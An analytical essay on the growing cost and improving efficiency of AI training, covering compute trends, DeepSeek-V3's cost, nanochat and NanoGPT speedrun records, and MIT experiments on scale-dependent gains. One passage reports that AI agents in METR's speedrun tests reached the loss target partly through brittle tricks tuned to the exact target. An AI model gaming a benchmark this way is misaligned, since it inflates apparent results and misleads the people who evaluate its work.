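The most expensive training runs have grown much faster than prices have changed. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Multiplying the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training cost by the gain in hardware price-performance gives

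3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the fivefold growth in compute. If 49% a year had applied throughout, cheaper chips would account for about a factor of ten in the 10,000-fold increase, and developers would have had to spend about 1,000 times as much money to supply the rest.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The compute trend starts in 2020, but the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and averages two very different periods. For compute to grow fivefold a year, spending would have had to grow 4.7-fold a year while price-performance was rising by 6% a year, but only 2.5-fold once it was doubling every year. Developers also seldom publish their costs, so outside researchers usually estimate them from the number of chips, the length of the run and chip prices. Dividing compute growth by the growth in these estimates therefore tends to reproduce roughly the price trend used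 to make them.

The formula above makes sense only if the cost figure covers computing alone, and Epoch AI's dashboard does not list what its 3.5 includes. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by Epoch AI researchers and others, found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That figure counted the value that chips and servers lose during the final training run, plus networking and electricity. It excluded salaries, which made up 29% to 49% of the cost of development for the few models where the study estimated them.

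The physical limits on these trends are easier to see than the financial ones. Since 2024, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training compute. If both rates continued, the share of new capacity used by the largest training runs would double every year.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. A hypothetical three-month training run using all of it would cost about $8.9 billion at October's H100 rental price, nearly 5,000 times the cost of retraining Chinchilla. An owner or long-term customer would pay far less, so any estimate of a frontier training run's cost depends on which price it uses.

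### Amodei's moving cost curve

In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why training bills rise while training gets cheaper. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes a curve that relates a model's performance to the money spent on training it. An innovation that doubles the value of compute shifts the whole curve, so a model that scores 40% on a coding test costs $5 million to train instead of $10 million, and one that scores 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million.

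Amodei writes that AI companies often find improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes find one that doubles efficiency, and very occasionally find one that raises it tenfold. In 2020, his team estimated that better algorithms made training 1.68 times as efficient each year. His guess for 2025 was about four times a year.

In his account, developers value greater intelligence so much that they put the whole saving into stronger models, choosing the performance effect over the access effect. The spending data fit this description. If the curve had shifted fourfold a year and developers had kept performance fixed, their training bills would have fallen by three quarters each year, but the bills rose 3.5-fold. This does not prove that cheaper training caused the extra spending, since AI companies also had rapidly growing revenue and eager investors.

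### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The essay responded to the excitement over DeepSeek-V3, which seemed to have come close to the best American models for very little money. DeepSeek's technical report on the model lists 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. The main training stage took 2.664 million, extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and fine-tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2.00 per chip-hour, which gives a total cost of $5.576 million.

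The number is plausible. By the usual rule, the model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so each chip would have averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second during the main stage. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed at 16 bits, which is at the top of Denain and Wu's range for ordinary training. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the chips could have run somewhat faster than this average.

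The $5.6 million is what it would cost to repeat the run with the method already worked out. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of the company's R1 reasoning models, one of which supplied outputs for fine-tuning V3. If the final run made up the same share of research computing as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the full computing bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million. The figure also depends on chip rents. The same chip-hours would have cost $4.7 million at the rent of October 2025 and $7.6 million a year later.

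Amodei thought the DeepSeek-V3 training run was on trend at best. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from several months earlier, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse by about a factor of two in compute. With costs falling fourfold a year, a model that much worse should cost about an eighth as much to train a year later.

If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $40 million, DeepSeek-V3 was 3.6 to 7.2 times cheaper to train. Correcting for its lower quality reduces this to a factor of 1.8 to 3.6 over a little less than a year. That is compatible with costs falling threefold or fourfold a year, but also with a slower decline. The comparison therefore supports Amodei's claim that DeepSeek had not broken with the trend, but it cannot confirm his estimate of the trend's speed. He was also judging a competitor, using his own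 company's undisclosed costs.

### Counting hardware gains twice

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes argues that fourfold a year is far too high for better algorithms alone. Over seven years, that rate would multiply the value of compute by about 16,000, though he allows that Amodei may have meant somewhat less, perhaps 3,000. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably total less than a factor of ten, excluding the original switch to the Transformer, today's standard design. He suspects that some of the remainder comes from counting the same gain under both software and hardware.

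In one of his examples, a company trains at 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilisation drops to 40% until the engineers bring it back to 60%. They could fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement. If the company had bought 50% more chips, an outside analyst would see 1.5 times as much compute at the same utilisation as before. Someone who multiplied this increase by the engineers' improvement would get 2.25, although the company can do only 1.5 times as much useful work.

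In his other example, a new chip computes faster with numbers stored in fewer bits, and engineers adapt the training method so that the model performs almost as well. If this cuts costs by a factor of 1.3, the gain could count as an algorithmic improvement, but the chip's higher number of operations per dollar already includes it.

Whether this second example involves double counting depends on the hardware series. Epoch AI's current series removes the gain from shorter numbers, so an analyst who used it would not count the factor of 1.3 under hardware. A measure of training efficiency based on the number of operations would not capture it either, because the model still needs as many operations as before. Multiplying the hardware and efficiency figures would therefore miss the saving.

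One commenter on the essay pointed out that Amodei was estimating the rate in 2025, not an average over seven years. Byrnes softened his wording but doubted that progress had sped up much, since the easiest improvements should have come first. Another commenter replied that the number of researchers had grown, which could make up for later improvements being harder to find.

A longer reply, most of it written by Anthropic's model Claude, argued that Byrnes relied on tests of too few innovations, and listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that those tests had left out. It also gave utilisation figures for large training efforts: 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and between 38% and 55% for three systems from 2024 and 2025. This narrow range supports Byrnes on utilisation. Engineers' work to keep bigger clusters busy has mostly kept utilisation from falling,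 so it should not be counted as a separate multiplier on top of growing compute.

A simpler way to reduce the disagreement is to read Amodei's fourfold guess as already including hardware, which seems to be what he meant. He writes that new hardware shifts the curve in the same way as better methods, and notes that the older figure of 1.68 left hardware out. On that reading, multiplying his number by the 49% gain in price-performance counts hardware twice. Dividing it by 1.49 instead leaves a factor of about 2.7 a year for everything else, or roughly 1,000 over seven years. That is still well above what Byrnes allows for the core algorithm, so better data and other improvements would have to supply about a factor of 100.

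## Records for retraining GPT-2 and other fixed targets

Amodei and Byrnes disagree about how much training methods have improved. A fairly direct test is to train a model with current methods to match an old result, then compare the training compute each required. This measures the catch-up rate, which is how fast the training compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it.

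In an early measurement, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI tracked the number of operations needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that they found a 44-fold drop by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Amodei's older figure of 1.68 comes from this work.

Dollar costs can fall faster than operation counts. The cost of training Pilz and colleagues' ImageNet classifier fell 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year (2.7-fold excluding cheaper chips). Some of the remaining fall may come from keeping chips busier or using numbers with fewer bits, neither of which reduces the operation count.

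### GPT-2 for $73

The best-documented case for language models is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that the original training cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, he reported using nanochat, a free program for training small language models, to train a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73. The training took 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100s. Karpathy described this as a 600-fold reduction in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

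"Beating GPT-2" means scoring higher on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the $73 model scored 0.2585. This comparison holds capability fixed, while the models differ in size and training text. The new model's settings imply about 730 million parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens into numbers, and 8.8 billion training tokens. GPT-2 has 1.6 billion parameters.

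The 600-fold figure depends on the hardware rental prices for both runs. At $1.70 an hour, the October 2025 rate for a one-year H100 contract, the later run would have cost $41, a reduction of more than 1,000-fold.

### Faster runs on nanochat

Karpathy and others soon improved on the January run. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes the changes up to 9 March, and RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the project, adds the run of 14 March. The costs in the table assume a rent of about $3 per chip-hour, as nanochat's documentation does.

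| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | More text in each training step |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More changes found by an AI agent |

The 14 March run was still the newest entry on 21 June. It cost nearly 1,100 times less than the original GPT-2.

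New training text saved more time than any other change. Karpathy replaced FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with Nvidia's ClimbMix, and the training time fell by 27%. He had tried three other datasets, and each had given worse results. The gain is real on CORE, but it is hard to know how far it extends to other tests, because text that resembles the test questions can raise the score by more than it improves the model in general. Comparing the training loss before and after the switch doesn't help, because the new dataset also changed the text used to measure the loss.

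Chance also affects the records. Karpathy trained the ClimbMix model seven times, and its scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2. The average was 0.2571, just above the target, but it would have been below without the best run. The 9 March record beat the target by a much wider margin, with an average of 0.2690 over five runs. Karpathy could probably have stopped that training a little earlier, but he also wanted to keep the loss below that of the previous record.

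### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of nanochat's methods came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest created by the researcher Keller Jordan. Under the rules in its repository, modded-nanogpt, contestants compete to be fastest at training a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on the web-text dataset FineWeb, using a machine with eight H100s. The data and hardware are fixed, so better text and cheaper chips can't contribute to a record. Contestants can change the model's architecture, the training method and the software that runs on the chips.

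The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. At a constant rate, training would have become about 6.5 times faster each year, far above any other estimate in this section.

The starting point explains most of the difference. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed the contest until April 2026, by which time contestants had set 82 records and achieved a 33-fold speedup. Training time fell by 57% in the roughly 15 months after record 19, set in January 2025, which is a 2.3-fold speedup. The speedup in the first eight months must therefore have been about 14-fold. Once contestants had dealt with the weaknesses of the first entry, progress slowed to roughly a twofold speedup per year.

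To see where the gains came from, a METR researcher classified the first 77 records with help from Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted from earlier work contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented for the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these give roughly the 31-fold total.

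The researcher also rated how non-obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times as fast, while deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only a further factor of about 1.5. One shallow change, switching to a newly released library called FlexAttention, gave a 30% speedup. The breakthroughs include Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure for adjusting the parameters), which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records came from inventions. The ratings are one person's judgement, though this pattern fits the change of pace after January 2025.

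Later records also took more work for each gain. METR estimates that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of labour before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. Early contestants could use ideas that other researchers had already developed. In total, METR puts the labour behind the 82 records at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. At $3 per chip-hour, this work cut the cost of the training run from $18 to less than $0.60. Spending that much makes economic sense only if the methods also help with other models, or if people enjoy the contest.

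These labour figures are very rough. METR interviewed two leading contestants and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. For the six records where METR could compare the two sources, the model's total was 37% below the contestants' own, so METR scaled the model's estimates up. The list of records also makes progress look easier than it was, because it leaves out the failed ideas on which the contestants said they had spent most of their time.

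### Gains found by AI agents

The last two nanochat records used a system that Karpathy calls autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the training code, runs an experiment and keeps changes that help. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The agent tested its changes on a 12-layer model, and they also cut the training time of the leaderboard's 24-layer model by 11%.

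For the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code. It found adjustments to settings and some new components, including "smear" and "backout". Both appear in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which lists the changes behind a series of records in 2025. So the agent saved human effort, but some of the best improvements it found were already public.

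METR tested agents on the speedrun, giving each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and AI use. The agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. In repeated measurements, Claude Opus 4.8's code was about 1.5% faster than that record, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. Two older models seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured them again. METR estimates that human contestants would have achieved a 1.5% gain for about $3,750.

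Some of the agents' changes worked only because the target was so exact. Opus 4.8 let training continue past its planned end and stopped it at the first check where the loss reached 3.28. GPT-5.5 stopped adjusting part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would have rejected both changes as brittle. The changes he would have accepted accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and as less useful for training other models than many human contributions.

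Other automated systems have beaten human records by small margins. In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had reached the target in a related optimizer contest in 2,930 training steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents needed about 10,000 runs and struggled to develop new ideas without human records to build on. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, from the company Recursive, reports that the company's system cut the main speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds in June. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results are better evidence of how the records arose than of what agents can do now.

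### Dividing up the saving

Cheaper hardware accounts for part of Karpathy's 600-fold reduction, and that part is fairly easy to estimate. In 2019, $8 paid for an hour on a TPU v3 unit with a peak speed of 420 trillion operations per second. In 2026, $3 paid for an hour on an H100 with a peak of 989 trillion at 16 bits, which is 6.3 times as much computing per dollar.

The remaining factor is about 94, or 1.9 per year. This is well below the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency used earlier as a central estimate, even though it includes better use of the chips.

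The total factor of 94 is well established, but its split between fewer operations and better use of the chips is not, because OpenAI never published how many tokens it trained GPT-2 on, counting repeats. Karpathy has put the number at about 100 billion. By the usual rule, GPT-2 would then have taken 9.6 × 10^20 operations, 22 times as many as the 4.3 × 10^19 in the first nanochat record. The remaining factor of 4.2 would come from better use of the chips, since nanochat reached about 50% of their peak speed and OpenAI would have reached only 12%. If OpenAI trained on three times as many tokens, the two factors become 67 and 1.4.

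*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the saving further, suggesting factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations such as faster code, and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. The hardware figure is based on Epoch AI's older estimate that computing per dollar grew 30% a year, and it agrees well with the 6.3 above, which was calculated differently. The other three factors are guesses that Byrnes offers as a quick check that his view of algorithmic progress could fit Karpathy's result. He says he did not examine the details.

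The guessed factor of 8 for data would make data the largest single contributor. Byrnes argues that the first nanochat record used educational text prepared much more carefully than GPT-2's text, which OpenAI gathered from pages linked on Reddit. He also expects better data to matter a lot on CORE especially, because it tests knowledge and reasoning. The switch to ClimbMix offers some support, because replacing one carefully filtered dataset with another made training 1.37 times as fast. But nobody seems to have measured the effect directly by training the nanochat model on GPT-2's original text.

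METR summarises separate estimates by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach. Both found that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, but their overall figures differ widely. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware, and Gundlach estimates a 75-fold fall in cost.

The totals differ because they measure different things. Gundlach's factor of 75 is the fall in cost from about $50,000 in 2019 to the $672 that Karpathy paid in 2024, when he first reproduced the largest GPT-2. It includes cheaper hardware but leaves out progress since 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware and 3 to fewer operations, mostly because of better data and fewer repeated passes through it. That leaves about 2.25 for better use of the chips. The hardware figure looks too high because it relies on a peak speed that the H100 doesn't reach in ordinary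 16-bit training. With the 16-bit peak, hardware contributes about 5.5 and better use of the chips about 4.5.

Whitfill's factor of 707 excludes cheaper hardware but includes anything that makes the same chip train faster, such as 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, a quicker way of doing one of the model's main calculations. If the operation count fell 1.6 to 1.7 times a year for seven years, it fell by a factor of 27 to 41. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 must then come from doing operations faster. A gain that large is possible when the comparison starts from badly optimised code. Byrnes thinks optimisation could speed up a "slapdash" first version about 20-fold, but a version from many months later perhaps only threefold. He also reasons that such gains are limited, because a chip can't exceed its peak speed.

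So the 707 can't simply be multiplied by the gain from cheaper chips. That would imply a cost reduction of more than 4,000-fold, several times what nanochat has achieved. The 1.6 a year is more useful for comparing training methods, but Gundlach's version holds the training data fixed. A rough allowance for better data raises it to about 2.2.

### From small models to large ones

All the GPT-2 evidence comes from tiny models. The first nanochat record used about 1/76,000 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and nanochat's documentation likens talking to its model to talking to a kindergartener. The speedrun model is even smaller.

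Some improvements carry over to larger models. Muon began in the speedrun and now trains models thousands of times as large. Karpathy accepts a change to nanochat only if it works across a range of model sizes, which should exclude the most brittle tricks. But even ordinary settings can depend on size. His 12-layer model trained best with half as much text per step as the 26-layer one, and correcting this setting produced the record of 5 February. Prime Intellect doubts that methods from this kind of contest will necessarily work at larger scales, or that developers would use them to train real models.

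Records on small models may also understate the progress that matters most to the largest developers, because some changes save a larger share of compute as models grow.

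## Controlled experiments on training efficiency

The GPT-2 records combine dozens of changes, so they show how much training improved but not which changes would matter in a larger run. A controlled experiment changes one part of the training method, keeps everything else the same and measures the compute saved. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran a series of these for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to explain a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated from released models. Most individual improvements explained very little of the gain. Most of the gain the team could account for came from two changes that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

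### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is the number of operations the old method needs to reach a certain loss, divided by the number the new method needs to reach the same loss. Researchers often quote it as a single factor, but the MIT team treats it as a function, f(C), of the old method's compute, C. The new method therefore needs C / f(C) operations to match an old-method run of C operations.

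If f(C) is 3 at every scale, the improvement is scale-invariant, and all developers save two thirds of their compute by switching. If f(C) rises from 3 for a small run to 30 for a large one, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a small developer still saves two thirds while a large one saves 97%.

### Removing one component at a time

The team measured f(C) at a single point by replacing one component of a modern Transformer with an older one and comparing how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because it was the lowest every version could reach. At 5.3, a model gives the correct token a typical probability of only 0.5%, so these were very weak models. The Transformer had 3.6 million parameters, and training it took less than 1/25,000 of the compute used for the first nanochat record. The team tried several learning rates for each version,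 since a component can do badly just because the settings suit the one it is compared with.

| Modern component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers that enter each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
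| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains were smaller in combination. The team built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, rescaling, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of language model that Transformers replaced, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the four small changes, because the step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both numbers.

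The researchers compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than it did in the Model T because the surrounding parts don't fit it, so the swap exaggerates the newer engine's contribution. The size of the effect is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9.

An earlier experiment found almost no interaction between changes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention gave separate gains of 1.84×, 1.87× and 1.06×. These multiply to 3.65×, and the measured combined gain was 3.48×. In the larger model, the predicted combined gain was 1.92× and the measured gain was 1.80×. Whether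 gains multiply may therefore depend on which changes are combined.

### LSTMs and Transformers at larger budgets

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size forward. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. To see how the gap between them changes with compute, the MIT team trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and modern and retro Transformers with up to 29 million. For each design, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute:

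loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the minimum achievable loss, and α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the loss above that minimum. They found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Ten times as much compute therefore removes 14.3% of the LSTM's loss above the minimum, compared with 18.5% for the retro Transformer and 19.3% for the modern one.

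Setting the LSTM and modern Transformer curves equal shows that f(C) grows as C to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much at 4.4. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 from the translation results in the original Transformer paper, so the extrapolation looks somewhat high but not absurd.

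The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel. By this measure, design changes since 2017 help a large developer little more than a small one. The slope also differed little between SGD and AdamW, although training with SGD was less stable.

### The Chinchilla correction and the total gain

The other scale-dependent improvement is the switch from Kaplan's split of the compute budget to Chinchilla's. The team estimated its effect without training any models for it. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was right, used it to predict the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and calculated how much compute a run using Chinchilla's split would need to reach the same loss.

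For a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the team's figure for 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget would train a model of 10 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The gain from rebalancing grows with the budget because Kaplan's rule puts a growing share of it into model size. The paper's formula puts this gain at a factor of about 1.0 at 10^19 operations, 1.8 at 10^21, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and 7.3 at 10^23.

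At the 2023 budget, the reconstructed gain has three parts:

- **352** for replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule
- **3.7** for the Chinchilla correction
- **2.6** for scale-invariant changes, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs that the team took from other studies

Together, the factors made training about 3,360 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023, which is a 2.1-fold gain each year. Because the factors multiply, the team compares their logarithms. On that scale, the first two account for 88% of the gain, and the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72%. The team set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

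The Chinchilla factor of 3.7 relies on the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, it falls to about 2.4. The total would hardly change, though, because the team calculated the Transformer's factor of 352 by dividing the estimated gap between an LSTM and a well-balanced retro Transformer by 3.7. A smaller Chinchilla factor would therefore make the Transformer's factor larger. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

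Two improvements whose benefit grows with compute account for the 88%. Switching to a Transformer also helped developers whose budgets never grew, so the 88% is not the share of the gain that required bigger budgets. At 10^16 operations, the paper estimates a total gain of about 20-fold over a decade. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over a third of the 3,360-fold gain, but it is less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would bring over the same period.

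### How the reference changes the rate

The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only its compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. According to the MIT team, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. The team assumes that its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2.

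| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

Although the company has invented nothing, training efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year in one column and not at all in the other. Both columns are correct, because an LSTM would need 6.7 times (4.1 × 1.63) as much compute each year to keep up with the company's models, while an ordinary Transformer would need only 4.1 times as much. Since nobody is going back to LSTMs, the Transformer figure is the better one for estimating how much next year's models will improve on this year's.

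Suppose another company uses the same method but keeps its budget constant, so its compute grows only 49% a year as computation per dollar rises. Its gain over an LSTM then grows by about 15% a year. Efficiency growth estimated from models with fast-growing budgets can therefore be too high for a developer with a small, constant budget. The earlier estimate that effective compute per dollar grows 4.5-fold a year (1.49 × 3) is reliable only if efficiency would also triple each year at constant compute.

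A scale-dependent improvement such as the Transformer also cuts the cost of matching last year's model when developers adopt it. Its advantage over LSTMs grows as models get larger, but that doesn't make it cheaper to repeat a Transformer run of the same size. Any further savings have to come from cheaper chips or new methods.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay from the AI research organisation Forethought, illustrates the difference with figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to Transformers, so progress at constant compute was much slower after the switch.

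*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes an even lower rate. One of the four estimates behind its forecasting model counts only the scale-invariant factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year from 2012 to 2023. That is probably too low even for a developer with a constant budget, because it leaves out better data and everything a small developer gained by switching to Transformers.

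### Extrapolation from tiny models

By the usual rule, the largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train. The estimate extends the curves to the 2023 budget, which is about 65,000 times larger. Epoch AI calls an earlier version's extrapolation heroic and points out that the difference in slope could change with scale. It also notes that the team had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips much older than the H100.

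Small errors in the slopes have very large effects over this distance. When the team changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Revisions have also changed the total substantially. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930 for the same period, about twice the latest figure, in its abstract for the 2026 ICML conference.

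The share from scale-dependent changes has been much steadier. MIT FutureTech, the researchers' group, put it at 91% for the 2025 compute frontier in a summary of the earlier version. This steadiness only weakly supports the conclusion, because the team assumes that the small changes have constant gains. Any real difference in slope will therefore outweigh those gains if one extends the curves far enough.

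The LSTM curve is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because there is very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and the MIT team acknowledges that a similar effort might find settings that make LSTMs scale better. Similarly, SGD seemed much worse than Adam (the basis of AdamW) for training Transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

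### Other changes in advantage with scale

The twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs may depend on scale too. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and found that the advantage over ordinary Transformers grows as a power of compute. They predicted that a design activating about 3% of its experts would be over seven times as efficient at 10^22 operations. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better.

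Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the MIT total to almost 12,000, within a factor of two of the 22,000, but it would count a 2025 design as progress made by 2023. The result matters more for the reference example, because the gain over an ordinary Transformer would also grow with the company's budget instead of staying at 2.

Other advantages shrink as models grow. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the fastest optimizers, including Muon from the NanoGPT speedrun, at the smallest size but only about 1.1 times as many at the largest. Many earlier papers had claimed a factor of 2. Wen and colleagues got as large a gain by adjusting only the learning rate in an AdamW recipe that several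 of those papers had used for comparison.

In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, the gain from the combined changes also shrank, from 3.48 times the efficiency in the smaller model to 1.80 times in the larger one, although the researchers class all three changes as independent of compute. Two other changes, which simplify how the model relates tokens to one another, made the smaller model much less efficient to train but hardly affected the larger one. The runs used a fixed number of steps and stopped well before the models had finished improving, so some of the differences may come from early training. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that a gain measured at one small size stays constant up to the frontier.

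### Better data

The MIT team ran no experiments on training data and left it out of their total because they judged published estimates of up to a threefold gain too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly by training models with a recipe and a dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which is close to GPT-2's training text, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

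At 10^19 operations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient and the newer recipe 3.7 times. These figures are fairly close to the factors of 8 and 5 that Byrnes guessed for data and learning algorithms in the nanochat comparison, which covers a similar period and similarly small models.

Patel and Han also measured both changes together. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is only about a third of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7. The shortfall is almost the same as in the MIT experiments. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply in compute savings.

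Filtering may matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from almost anything and would have to repeat a heavily filtered dataset many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, part of the twelvefold gain would disappear for frontier models. New text written by experts or generated by other models could still help them, but Patel and Han did not test either.

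### Long context and post-training

The MIT experiments trained on passages of 128 tokens, so they could not measure gains from methods that let a model handle long documents. Byrnes raises a related puzzle in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*: an earlier version of the MIT paper seemed to explain the whole historical gain while leaving out methods that should have contributed. The total in the latest version is lower, which leaves some room for those methods.

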